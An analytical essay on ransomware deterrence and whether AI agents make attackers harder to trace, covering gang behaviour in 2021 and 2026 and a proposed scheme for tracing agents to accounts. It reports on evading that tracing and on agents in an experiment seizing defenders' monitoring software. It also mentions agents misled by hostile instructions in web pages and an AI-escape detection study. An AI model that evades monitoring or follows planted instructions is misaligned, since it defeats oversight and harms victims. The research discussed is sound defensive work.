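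Other criminals reacted the same week. The administrator of XSS, a large Russian-language forum, banned all ransomware business and complained of "too much PR". Exploit, a rival forum, followed. The gangs REvil and Avaddon jointly barred their affiliates from attacking governments, hospitals, schools and charities in any country, and required advance approval for every other target. BitMix, a service that several gangs used to disguise the origin of their cryptocurrency, stopped working.

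DarkSide's closure is poor evidence that it feared publicity, because it had lost its servers and money and may have had no choice. REvil and Avaddon are better evidence, since they changed their rules without losing anything comparable. Intel 471 thought they were trying to get out of the spotlight and had not "suddenly" discovered "the error of their ways".

The new approval rule makes sense given how gangs divide the money. The security company Secureworks reports that DarkSide offered affiliates 75–90% of each ransom and took in about $90 million in less than a year. At those rates, an affiliate who extorted $5 million from the pipeline would have earned around $4 million, and the operators at most $1.25 million. The operators' share of the $90 million was between $9 million and $22.5 million, and they lost the business that produced it. An affiliate can join another gang. At the end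 of May, REvil's leak site, where the gang published stolen data, listed a victim that DarkSide had allegedly attacked. So operators have a much stronger reason than affiliates to avoid conspicuous targets, and they have to impose that caution on their affiliates.

### How long the caution lasted

Analysts disagreed even about whether attacks fell. Allan Liska of Recorded Future saw the leak sites dip and then return to normal within about two weeks, with 10 to 15 new victims a day, according to a Reuters story that The Cyber Post republished. Uploads to ID Ransomware, a website that helps victims identify the malware that hit them, fell sharply and then rose above their earlier level. One researcher suggested that some gangs had paused and were clearing a backlog. Another firm, Arctic Wolf, noticed no change.

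Secureworks counted 269 names on 19 leak sites between 13 May and 21 June, or about seven a day. That is well below Liska's figure, so either the two companies watched different sites or the recovery was patchy. CrowdStrike saw attacks on large organisations decline in early June, which supports the second explanation (*Big Game Hunting TTPs Continue to Shift After DarkSide Pipeline Attack*, 2021). Leak sites are also a poor measure of attacks, because gangs mostly use them to shame victims who refuse to pay. When Avaddon closed in June, it released decryption keys for 2,934 victims, but its site had named fewer than 400 of them.

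Several of the gangs that had retreated came back. In late July a new ransomware called BlackMatter appeared, and CrowdStrike judged from its code that it was very probably DarkSide's successor. REvil kept attacking at a high pace until its websites went offline on 13 July, after its attack on the software company Kaseya. The sites were back on 7 September. On the forums, people got round the bans by advertising in vague or coded language.

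Conti, the gang that showed the least restraint, did best. It imposed no apparent limits on its affiliates, who attacked hospitals without hesitation, and CrowdStrike saw no sign that the pipeline affair had slowed it down. Conti accounted for about 19% of the negotiating firm Coveware's cases in both the third and fourth quarters of 2021, more than any other gang. Ransomware forced Ireland's health service to shut down all its computer systems on the same day that REvil and Avaddon promised to spare hospitals.

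The risk from publicity therefore seems to have fallen mainly on the gang behind the one attack that everybody noticed. Gangs still have a reason to avoid an attack like that. But Conti's success suggests that, for most of 2021, attacking hospitals and local governments did not draw enough attention to put a gang in danger.

### Who paid, and how much

Coveware's records are more useful than leak sites for testing whether gangs changed their targets, because they include victims who paid. The second-quarter payments in this table are calculated from the percentage changes that Coveware published.

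| 2021 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median payment | about $47,000 | $71,674 | $117,116 |
| Average payment | about $136,600 | $139,739 | $322,168 |
| Victims with 101–1,000 employees | 38% | 44% | – |
| Victims with 1,000–10,000 employees | – | 8% | 14% |

In the third quarter of 2021 the median payment rose by 52.5% while the average barely changed. We would expect this if gangs collected fewer enormous ransoms and more mid-sized ones, because a few enormous payments can raise an average without affecting the median. Coveware's *Ransomware attackers down shift to 'Mid-Game' hunting in Q3 2021* (2021) attributes the change to the pipeline attack and adds that Coveware had intelligence that gangs were avoiding victims whose disruption might provoke a national response.

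At least one attacker described the choice in those terms. Coveware's *Law enforcement pressure forces ransomware groups to refine tactics in Q4 2021* (2022) quotes an affiliate of the LockBit gang who was asked whether the pipeline attack had been wise. The affiliate answered that an attacker might hit the jackpot once but would provoke a conflict between governments and soon be found, so it made more sense to take "stable small sums" from medium-sized firms without any fuss. The affiliate was weighing the same decision as the gang in the break-even calculation and favored giving up money, though this is one person's statement to an interviewer.

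Coveware sells ransom negotiation and sees only the victims who hire it, so a change in its clientele would look like a change in the gangs' behaviour. It also has a commercial interest in persuading mid-sized companies that they are likely targets. That interest matters even if it reported its figures honestly, because several explanations fit the same numbers and Coveware chose the one about targets.

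Another possible explanation is that the gangs that specialised in very large victims had gone. DarkSide collected an average of about $1.9 million from the 47 victims that Elliptic identified as paying, roughly 14 times Coveware's average. Without DarkSide, and without REvil for part of the summer, the largest payments would become rarer even if no other gang changed its behaviour. That would be closer to incapacitation than to deterrence.

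Better defences are another possible explanation. Coveware itself points out that the pipeline attack frightened chief executives into spending on security, and that insurers were demanding better protection before renewing policies. If large firms became harder to attack, gangs would have moved to easier targets even if they feared nobody. This is less likely to explain the third quarter, which began less than two months after the attack, because big companies seldom rebuild their security that fast and insurance renewals are spread over a whole year. It is much more plausible for the fourth quarter.

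The fourth quarter also fits the idea of "mid-sized" hunting less well than Coveware suggests. In the third quarter the growing group was companies with 101 to 1,000 employees, but in the fourth it was companies ten times larger, where the average payment was well over $1 million. Gangs also still attacked very large companies. Coveware reports that 82% of victims had fewer than 1,000 employees, yet the average victim had 8,650. Even if every victim in the two smaller size groups had been as large as its group allowed, the remaining 4% or so must have averaged more than 100,000 employees. At most one victim in twenty was that large, but these are among the biggest employers in the world, and attacks on them are hard to keep quiet.

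Coveware's third-quarter report said that gangs were avoiding large victims for fear of the response, but also that arrests were too rare to deter them. Coveware found fewer than 20 arrests worldwide for about 25,000 serious ransomware attacks in 2020, or 0.08%. It put the average payment at about $140,000 and an attacker's costs at $2,500. The gang in the earlier example, which stood to lose $10 million, would break even on such an attack at a 1.4% chance of punishment, 17 times the arrest rate, so ordinary attacks were safe enough to continue. The report's two statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if attacking a pipeline carries a much greater risk and if gangs feared the reaction of governments rather than arrest, which would support the fear view.

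The evidence that gangs held back in 2021 is modest. They wrote new rules, an affiliate explained the reasoning, and victims' payments shifted in the direction expected from restraint, too quickly for better defences to be a likely cause. A count of rich victims that gangs broke into and then let go would be far stronger evidence, but nobody has published one.

Even a gang that wants to stay unnoticed may attract attention. Murphy and Stone argued that attackers can't predict the damage they will do, and Coveware, which deals with the gangs directly, likewise said they had shown no real ability to tell which companies a country depends on. A gang can easily look up a company's revenue, but it is harder to find out that the company runs the billing system for half the clinics in a region.

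### Groups that want to be noticed

The September 2026 attack on the FBI is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable attackers avoid attention. The extortion group ShinyHunters used a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software to take over the bureau's jobs website. *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the group then moved on to the bureau's cloud servers and took two to three terabytes of data. According to *FBI touts another ShinyHunters arrest in response to data breach* (Greig, 2026), the data covered nearly every FBI employee and included home addresses and medical records. The group defaced the site and sent samples of the data to journalists.

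ShinyHunters had a business reason to do this. In May the FBI had warned that the group often exaggerates what it has stolen and may threaten victims with embarrassing pictures that don't exist (ABC News, *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal*, 2026). A victim who believes that has less reason to pay. ShinyHunters gave the bureau a week to correct or withdraw the warning, and later called the whole affair a "marketing campaign" (DiMolfetta, *ShinyHunters says it won’t publish FBI data*, 2026).

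ShinyHunters had a large stake in its reputation. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reports the FBI's estimate that the group was behind more than 140 breaches and had collected at least $70 million, or up to about $500,000 a breach. If robbing the FBI persuaded future victims to pay a tenth more, another 140 breaches would bring in an extra $7 million. The warning was also apparently accurate. Sekoia, a security company that has tracked the group for months, says in *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* that the group's public claims have repeatedly exceeded what victims later confirmed. Because of that record, the group gains more than most would from one theft that nobody can doubt.

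The audience also included rivals. Earlier in September, ShinyHunters had taken over the leak site of Clop, an older ransomware gang. *Clop Ransomware Responds to ShinyHunters Amid Eight-Figure Demands* (Waqas, 2026) reports that ShinyHunters demanded at least $10 million, with interest, and a public apology.

ShinyHunters claimed the FBI breach on 23 September, and arrests soon followed. Five days later, police in Jordan detained a 17-year-old whom journalists and researchers had already named as a leading member, and who is reportedly helping the FBI find the others. In the second week of October, the FBI arrested a 54-year-old Canadian who had written a book on negotiating with extortionists. Prosecutors have charged him with conspiracy to extort, but he has not been convicted. The FBI also took down much of the group's infrastructure. On 9 October, the group announced that it would soon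 leave the messaging service Telegram because the FBI had reportedly arrested several of its members.

By contrast, British police took 22 months to arrest an alleged member of Scattered Spider after its attacks on casinos. The comparison is a little unfair, because Dutch police already had a suspect in custody when ShinyHunters claimed the FBI breach. But the teenager in Jordan was not hard to identify, since reporters had done it. The change in September seems to have been that governments were willing to put more effort into detaining him. Publicity appears to have raised the chance of arrest for someone already identified, which is usually the least likely step toward punishment.

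ShinyHunters also held back the stolen FBI files. On 28 September, two days before the deadline it had given the FBI, it told Cox (2026), in *FBI Hackers Say They Won't Publish Massive Trove of FBI Employee Data*, that it had never intended to publish them. It told other outlets that it didn't want the feud to escalate. This could be an unusual form of restrictive deterrence, in which a group commits a highly provocative theft but refrains from the most harmful use of what it stole. Or the group may have lost its nerve after the Dutch arrest. If it is telling the truth, its deadline was a bluff, as the FBI had more or less alleged in its warning. Arghire (2026), in *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward*, reports that the group repeated the marketing claim even after the FBI announced the arrest of a suspected leader.

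ShinyHunters has survived since 2020 despite the conviction of its founders. Sekoia explains this by describing it as a brand that several separate groups of attackers now share. Everyone who uses the name therefore benefits from the fame of an attack, but only the people police find go to prison. Someone who joins afterwards gets the reputation for stealing from the FBI without having taken the risk. *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in late November somebody claimed on a new leak site that the group had returned, though nobody had verified the claim. The identity company Okta linked a former affiliate to a different group, called INCEPTION.

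Arrest is still a serious harm to the individuals, who are more exposed to it than Conti's members in Russia ever were, yet seek far more attention. This may be partly because many of them are young, or because they value fame for its own sake. They may also have expected the slow response that Scattered Spider got, in which case their successors can estimate the risk better after the events of that autumn.

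### When the attacker is a government

State hackers seldom want publicity, but their opponents publicize their attacks. The United States names the country it holds responsible, charges individual officers who will probably never stand trial, and imposes sanctions. It hopes exposure will embarrass the other government, frighten the people who work for it, or harm its trade and diplomacy.

North Korea is the clearest case of publicity failing to restrain a capable group. Secureworks reported that North Korean hackers were using ransomware against prominent companies two years after the WannaCry charges against Park Jin Hyok. American agencies have since blamed a North Korean campaign they call TraderTraitor for a series of large cryptocurrency thefts. On about 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, within minutes. Two days later,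 the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the theft. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) calls it the biggest theft of cryptocurrency in history.

The thieves were identified quickly and publicly. They had good reason to expect this, because it had happened after their earlier thefts, but they still attempted a much bigger one. The WannaCry complaint and the Binance alert both came from good detective work, but investigators couldn't act on it across a border. If the chance of arresting an identified North Korean officer is close to zero, raising the chance of identification to 100% adds almost no deterrence.

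Sanctions may even have increased the reward for theft. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports American officials' concern that North Korea steals cryptocurrency to get round sanctions and obtain foreign currency. Foreign currency is worth more to a government that has few lawful ways to earn it. A country already under heavy sanctions also has little left to lose from new ones.

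Naming the thief could still reduce the gain from the theft. The FBI published the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money and asked exchanges and other firms to refuse any transaction connected with them. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes the thieves spending days on thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide where the money came from. Even if the firms froze a tenth of the money, North Korea would still have about $5.7 billion.

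Sanctions on a criminal gang can have a similar effect, because they make it illegal for American victims to pay. In June 2021 a sanctioned gang that CrowdStrike calls Indrik Spider started labelling its ransomware PayloadBIN, which resembled the name of another gang's leak site. The gang had disguised its software at least once before. CrowdStrike thinks it was trying to hide from the police and so escape the sanctions. The sanctions clearly mattered to the gang, but it responded by relabelling its attacks rather than reducing them.

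These cases are a biased sample, because an attack that a government decided against leaves no record. North Korea is also close to the worst case for deterrence, whereas China trades with the countries that accuse its hackers, and its officers may want to travel. The Record reported in October 2026 that the United States was offering $10 million for an accused member of the Chinese group Hafnium. Such a reward makes foreign travel riskier for the accused and gives colleagues a reason to inform on them. To test whether this pressure works, researchers would have to compare state teams' activity before and after exposure with that of similar unexposed teams, and allow for the possibility that exposed teams become harder to see. The theft from Binance can't show whether charges restrain Chinese spies, or whether fear of retaliation keeps any government from attacking a power grid.

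### Whether restraint survives a crowd

Even if a few large gangs do avoid pipelines and hospitals, their restraint protects the public only if they carry out most of the attacks. For example, if gangs that vet their targets carry out 2,000 attacks in a quarter, and only one attack in 10,000 causes a national emergency, the chance of at least one emergency that quarter is 18%. If small operators who don't vet their targets carry out the same 2,000 attacks, and one in 1,000 causes an emergency, the chance is 86%.

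The large gangs might then conclude that caution is pointless, because the crackdown will come whatever they do. Murphy and Stone raised this worry, but the events of 2021 suggest it is somewhat overstated. Because of DarkSide's attack, other gangs lost places to advertise and a money-laundering service. But they got round the advertising bans within weeks, and only DarkSide lost its servers, its money and its name.

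Crowding could also weaken a large gang's caution by making each attack less remarkable. Liska put the normal rate in 2021 at 10 to 15 named victims a day. Comparitech's count for the third quarter of 2026 averages about 29 a day, although the two firms may count differently. An attack on a hospital that would have led the news in a quiet month may get only brief coverage in a busy one, and the police can't give every case the effort that the FBI put into its own. Each attack then carries less risk of attracting attention, and a large gang might decide that hospitals have become ordinary victims.

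Small operators also don't depend on the ransomware groups and forums that enforced the rules of 2021. REvil could require affiliates to get targets approved because they needed its software, and XSS could ban ransomware advertisements because gangs needed somewhere to recruit. An operator whose AI agent writes the software and does the affiliate's work needs neither a supplier nor a place to recruit, so no group or forum can forbid it to attack a pipeline.

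The 2026 figures show little restraint by the large gangs. Coker reports that claimed attacks rose 27% between the second and third quarters, and that attacks on healthcare rose 39%, on government 36% and on education 50%. REvil and Avaddon had declared all three sectors off limits in 2021. In one of the quarter's most visible cases, the Rhysida gang demanded $2.3 million from the State of Berlin and published 5.7 terabytes of its data, including citizens' personal information, when the government refused.

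Small newcomers can't account for all of that growth. Qilin and The Gentlemen, the two busiest gangs, together made about 27% of all claims in each quarter, so their claims grew about as fast as everyone else's. Comparitech's totals don't show which gangs attacked the hospitals. If Qilin and The Gentlemen avoided hospitals while smaller groups didn't, some restraint has survived among the largest gangs. A count of each gang's victims by sector would show whether that happened.

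## Whether automated attacks are harder to trace

Murphy and Stone expect attackers to be less afraid because AI will hide who they are. Whether AI can hide a capable gang well enough to change its decisions depends on which clues investigators use and how many of those clues come from work that an AI agent can take over.

### How the FBI connected Park Jin Hyok to WannaCry

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as reducing uncertainty about how an attack happened, what kind of operation it was, and who was responsible and why. They argue against treating it as a technical problem that is either solvable or not.

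The American case against Park, the North Korean programmer charged over WannaCry, shows the process in unusual detail. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement of more than 170 pages, reports that the FBI used about 100 search warrants covering some 1,000 email and social media accounts and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to foreign countries.

Investigators first connected the attacks to each other. The malware that damaged Sony Pictures in 2014, the malware used to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and WannaCry shared code, encryption keys or other technical features. The attackers had also reused email accounts, aliases, computers, and proxy services that hide a user's location. They had opened some of the accounts from internet addresses in North Korea. Few North Koreans have open access to the internet, so Shields inferred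 that the government had approved of the users' activity.

Identifying a person as well as a country took a different kind of evidence. Park worked for Chosun Expo, which Shields describes as a front company for the North Korean government, and spent a few years in the Chinese city of Dalian doing ordinary programming for paying clients. While there, he used email accounts in his own name, which shared devices and internet addresses with accounts in the name of "Kim Hyon Woo", an alias the attackers used. In 2011 someone at Chosun Expo also emailed a client Park's résumé, with his photograph. A second person used one of the hacking accounts to discuss shipping commodities to North Korea.

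If AI agents had written the malware and the phishing emails, the attacks might have had no code in common. The résumé and the clients' emails would still exist, because they came from Park's job, but AI could have broken the connection between them and the attacks. People reuse accounts, servers and programs partly because setting up new ones is tedious, and an agent could easily prepare a fresh set for every victim. So reuse is also a clue that comes from human labour, even though it looks purely technical.

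| Clue | Why it exists | What an AI agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | People sleep and take breaks | Disappears if the agent works unattended |
| Language errors | The writer's first language | Disappears if AI writes the messages |
| Coding style | A programmer's habits | The model's habits replace it |
| Reused malware, servers and accounts | Reuse saves work | Fades if the operator has the agent build new ones |
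| Informers | Attackers need partners and suppliers | Fewer partners, so fewer informers |
| Money trail | Someone has to collect and spend the money | Little change |
| Seized devices | Attackers keep files and messages | May now include the agent's instructions and logs |
| Records at an AI company | The agent uses a hosted model | New |

### Working hours, language and tactics

An attacker's working hours alone have never been enough to identify them. In Security Boulevard's *Can AI Solve the Hacker Attribution Problem?*, a former Justice Department lawyer recalls a series of break-ins at the New York Times that followed East Asian office hours, including breaks for tea and lunch. This suggested that the attackers worked for a government but didn't prove it. An AI agent that runs overnight removes this pattern only if nobody has to supervise it. The people who stole the Mexican government's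 data in early 2026 typed more than 1,000 prompts, each of which indicated that someone was awake at the time.

Faster attacks also leave less evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape control, points out that human attackers leave traces while they plan, communicate and acquire resources, and that a capable agent could do all of this in much less time.

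Analysts also recognise groups by their tactics, meaning the techniques they prefer and the order in which they use them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could imitate these tactics. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the identities of five state-linked groups, using public profiles from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The agents carried out 20 attacks on two simulated networks, each with an AI defender. All ten attacks on the simpler network succeeded. In those, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. The lowest figure was for Lazarus, the group to which Shields assigns Park.

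Balassone and colleagues conclude that attribution based on tactics is collapsing, but the percentages don't show that an analyst would name the wrong group. Many groups use the same techniques, so an agent posing as one group might match another's profile about as well. The agents also didn't use phishing, custom malware or encrypted control channels, or try to destroy evidence. An investigator looking for Lazarus's encryption keys or email accounts, as the FBI did, would not have found them.

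The experiment is better evidence that attackers who use the same AI look alike. All five impostors opened with the same scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agent took over the defenders' monitoring software, which none of the profiles included. If real groups adopt the same agents, analysts will learn less from tactics about who was behind an attack, even when no one is trying to deceive them.

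### Who wrote the code, and who wrote the message

Coding style was already a weak clue to a program's author before AI. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) reviews tests in which software accurately identified programmers from their coding competition entries. Accuracy dropped sharply on short fragments from real projects and on authors the software had not seen before, and edits that left a program's behaviour unchanged could ruin it. Malware often presents all of these problems. AI adds to them because a model can rewrite a program to look different but work the same. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) notes that even models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do this.

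*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports high accuracy in identifying which AI model wrote a program, based on patterns in the structure of the code. In such tests the software picks from a fixed list of models, but a real investigator doesn't know whether the right model is on the list.

The code in malware may also be the least useful evidence of which AI agent wrote it. *AgenTag* (2026) tried to identify AI coding agents from their contributions to software projects. The agents' descriptions of their changes worked nearly as well as all the evidence combined, and the code itself was the weakest signal. Attackers don't normally send victims such descriptions, although some accidentally leave an agent's notes behind.

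Investigators who can tell which AI model wrote an attacker's text know which company to ask for records. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked leading models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35% of texts from eight other developers. The three best detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models that anyone can download. An investigator who trusted these detectors could ask Anthropic for records that never existed. Such errors are especially harmful because attackers who want to avoid leaving records with a company have good reason to choose a downloadable model.

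Desai and colleagues also tested whether AI models can identify who wrote a single text, with no web access and no list of suspects. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent comments on Reddit, a discussion site, and 79% of those in a forum about the programming language C++. It identified 69% of users who had posted more than 500 times in a forum over the previous year, compared with 2% of those who had not posted there. Across the public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence in its answer.

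A model can recognise only people whose writing it has probably seen, so someone who posts only on a closed Russian forum may be safe. Letting AI do the writing is the best protection. The models named the author of only 1–4% of peer reviews that detection software had labelled AI-generated. Having AI paraphrase a human text helped less, cutting Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 16.8% to 10.4%. A gang whose agent writes its ransom notes therefore reveals little through them, though a member who boasts online in his own words may still reveal a lot. The risk from boasting matters most for groups that seek fame, such as ShinyHunters.

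An attacker can also frame someone by imitating their writing style. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users and then to guess the author. Among users it knew well and could already identify, it attributed the imitation to the real user in 74 of 166 cases. A style match can therefore justify investigating a suspect further, but it is weak grounds for an arrest.

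### What agents leave behind

Attackers who use a hosted model leave its provider a record that didn't exist when people did the work. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes what a provider can log for each request: the input, the output, the time, the session and the account, which may be linked to a payment. Stored prompts can be better evidence than anything in the Park case, because they may contain the order to attack. But the provider can't see what the agent does outside the conversation, which is all the victim can see. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, each company had only part of the evidence, and they identified the source only after their investigations connected.

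An agent can sometimes reveal who operates it, although Murphy and Stone argue that it can't, partly because it won't know. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, quote its user's email address while explaining who had written a text. An agent with access to its operator's files could know much more.

Agents also make careless mistakes. In one experiment by Balassone and colleagues, the defending agent left a readable password in a temporary folder, and the attacking agent found it. An attacker's agent could make the same mistake. None of the attacking agents used the usual methods of hiding traffic or destroying evidence, even when they were imitating groups known for them. Their prompts described the groups' documented habits, but that apparently wasn't enough to make them hide their activity. Axios reports similar errors by real criminals in 2026,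 including exposed servers and prompts left inside malware. These are mistakes by beginners with new tools, and they will probably become rarer.

Criminals who run a model on their own computer leave no record with a provider. They can do this with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. If they rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead, they still have an account there, and Chocron and colleagues include such companies in their tracing scheme. Buying or renting hardware to run the model still leaves records, and police who seize the machine may find every prompt on it, but they have to identify the attacker first.

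Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because running those takes technical skill and a lot of computing power. So the attackers best able to avoid leaving records with an AI company are the skilled ones, who were already the hardest to catch, while the novices that AI brings in are more exposed. This gap will narrow as open models become easier to run.

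### Tracing an agent to its owner's account

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an attacking agent to the account running it. An authorised investigator, such as a police agency, places a distinctive signal in something the agent is about to read, then asks AI providers to search their logs for that signal within a narrow window of time. If a session contains the signal, the provider can identify the account that was running the agent.

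The simplest signal an investigator can plant is a unique string of characters, such as an invented reference number. This works almost perfectly if the operator isn't trying to hide, although ordinary processing, such as summarising a page before the model reads it, can accidentally remove the string. Software that deliberately rewrites everything will destroy it. For operators who are hiding, the investigator instead plants several ordinary features, such as the layout or subject matter of a web page, chosen secretly from a longer list. Each feature is common, but the combination should be rare. The provider counts a session as a match if it contains enough of these features.

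The researchers tested this on web pages, on conversations, and on an agent breaking into 15 practice websites. The table shows how often the provider found the marked session when the investigator planted five features. The provider needed three matches for conversations and four for web pages and the agent.

| Setting | No evasion | Operator rephrases everything | Operator knows the list and rewrites those features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
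|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rate in the last column limits what one search can prove. If 10,000 sessions were active at a provider during the window, a 3.6% rate would produce about 360 false matches alongside the real one. Stricter settings reduce false matches, and repeating the search should too. If the investigator planted a fresh set of features on three occasions and required a match each time, on average fewer than one of the 10,000 sessions would be a false match, and the search would still find the attacker about 90% of the time. These estimates assume that errors are independent across the three searches. The false-match rate also comes from only 150 sessions. In the hacking test, the marked sessions were longer than the unmarked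 ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion makes the agent much less effective, because it alters features the agent needs in order to work. The hacking agent solved 39% of its tasks when the investigator had planted six features, and 17% when the operator's software rewrote them. That drop would have discouraged a human attacker paid by the hour. But an operator whose labour is almost free can make up the difference by trying a little over twice as often, though the extra attempts give investigators more chances to plant something.

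The scheme also works only if the investigator knows where the agent will go next, the operator uses a provider, and the provider keeps logs. It would work best against a long campaign with a predictable list of targets. A company that discovers a theft a week later would be too late to use it, unless it had planted signals in advance.

### From an account to an arrest

Tracing an attack to an account may not identify the attacker, because criminals can open accounts with stolen identities or take over other people's, and several people may share one, as they did in the Park case. The account's owner may also be innocent. Chocron and colleagues describe agents that cause harm because their instructions were careless or because a web page they read contained hostile instructions. An operator who did order an attack could offer either excuse, while a human burglar could offer neither. Stored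 prompts would often show whether the operator ordered the attack, if the provider still had them.

Identifying a person requires older kinds of evidence, such as payments, devices, real names and people willing to talk. AI can help investigators with some of this. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses publicly available models to link pseudonymous accounts to real identities. It warns that providers will struggle to block such searches because each step looks like harmless summarising or ranking. Both police and criminals looking for an informer can use these methods.

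Arresting an attacker is a separate problem from identifying one. The FBI had Park's name, employer and photograph, but PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported that he was believed to be in North Korea. Even a perfect tool for tracing AI agents would therefore not have made him more likely to go to prison.

### Whether more attacks dilute the risk

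A shortage of investigators' time may limit the tracing of attacks more than the quality of the clues does. Chocron and colleagues argue that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, but that investigators can't handle enough cases because each requires its own records, experts and permissions, and brings its own delays. They compare this with the backlog at NIST, the American agency that adds details to public records of software flaws. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. Attacks are harder to process than flaws. In England and Wales, the number of offences per police employee was already rising before AI agents could run an attack.

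An operator's risk of being caught depends partly on who carries out the extra attacks. Suppose 1,000 operators each carry out ten attacks, and the police can solve 100 of the 10,000 cases, chosen at random. Each attack then has a 1% chance of being solved, and each operator has about a 10% chance of being caught for at least one.

Suppose 1,000 operators carry out ten attacks each and police catch 100 of them. If AI lets the same operators carry out 100 attacks each and police still catch 100 people, the risk per attack falls from 1% to 0.1%, but each operator's chance of being caught stays at about 10%. They earn ten times as much for the same risk. If AI instead brings in 9,000 new operators who also carry out ten attacks each, the risk per attack is again 0.1%, but each operator's chance of being caught falls to 1%. Police don't choose cases at random, though, and will still prioritize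 a gang that attacks a pipeline, so the lower risk mostly benefits people who attack little-known victims.

AI agents could help investigators handle more work. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing attribution techniques go largely unused because experts are scarce, and expects agents to supply some of the missing expertise. The tests so far are discouraging, though most involve older models. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes CyberThreat-Eval, an evaluation that followed analysts' real work, from sorting 488 articles to drafting a report that named a culprit. No language model met the standard that working analysts need, but the evaluation didn't include agents, which can look things up and check them.

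Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026), in *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, asked ChatGPT to identify an attacker from the technical headers of phishing emails. It sometimes confidently named someone based on forged headers, whereas human analysts concluded that the headers couldn't identify anybody. The study was small and informal, but this kind of error is dangerous because an attacker who forges a header could get someone else investigated.

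Scoring can make automated attribution systems look better than they are. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that attributes attacks to known groups and countries, and counts an attribution as correct if the right answer appears in any of three attempts. A system that is right half the time would score 87.5% on that measure if its attempts were independent. An investigator with three different answers would still have to work out which one to believe.

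Even excellent AI investigators would speed up only part of the process. An agent can compare malware samples overnight, but it can't make a foreign government answer one of the 85 requests in the Park case. In the earlier invented example, investigators identified three attackers in ten and the chance of punishment was 1.35%. With the same arrest and conviction rates, identifying every attacker would raise the chance of punishment only to 4.5%.

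The small attacker with an AI agent breaks even at a 0.59% chance of conviction. At those arrest and conviction rates, his attacks become profitable only if AI cuts the share of attackers identified from 30% to below about 13%. The gang breaks even at a 10% chance when it attacks a conspicuous victim, so it would go ahead even if investigators identified every attacker, unless police also arrested more than one in nine of them.

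## How much labour AI has removed, and who has been caught using it

The break-even calculation assumed that an AI agent cuts the labour cost of a small attack from $2,000 to $50. The evidence on whether that is realistic is mixed, largely because it covers different people and different months. Forum users mostly report that AI hasn't made hacking much easier, but in the autumn of 2026 investigators found operators who had used agents to break into dozens of organisations within weeks.

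### What criminals on forums did with AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to an AI model. By 10 December 2025 they had 97,895 threads that began after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. An earlier study of the same question had covered 160 threads.

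There were too many threads to read them all, so the researchers chose 3,203. They took 300 at random and another 300 spread across the topics their software had identified. A small open-weight model flagged the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of the flagged threads were irrelevant. The rest were long and detailed, but unrepresentative because few forum users discuss AI coding seriously. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

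Novices gained little from AI. From 2023 sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had no safeguards and knew about hacking. Most replies were requests for free access, and the researchers found no significant evidence that any novice had built a working tool this way. People claiming to be the developers of one such chatbot admitted it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. Novices who tried ordinary chatbots couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for next. They also needed new code less than outsiders might expect, because ready-made scripts already circulate on the forums. That fits Saxe's objection that most attackers reach their goals with old methods.

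Skilled users saved time, mostly on ordinary programming, where they used a chatbot instead of searching the web for error messages. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or to make malware meaningfully better.

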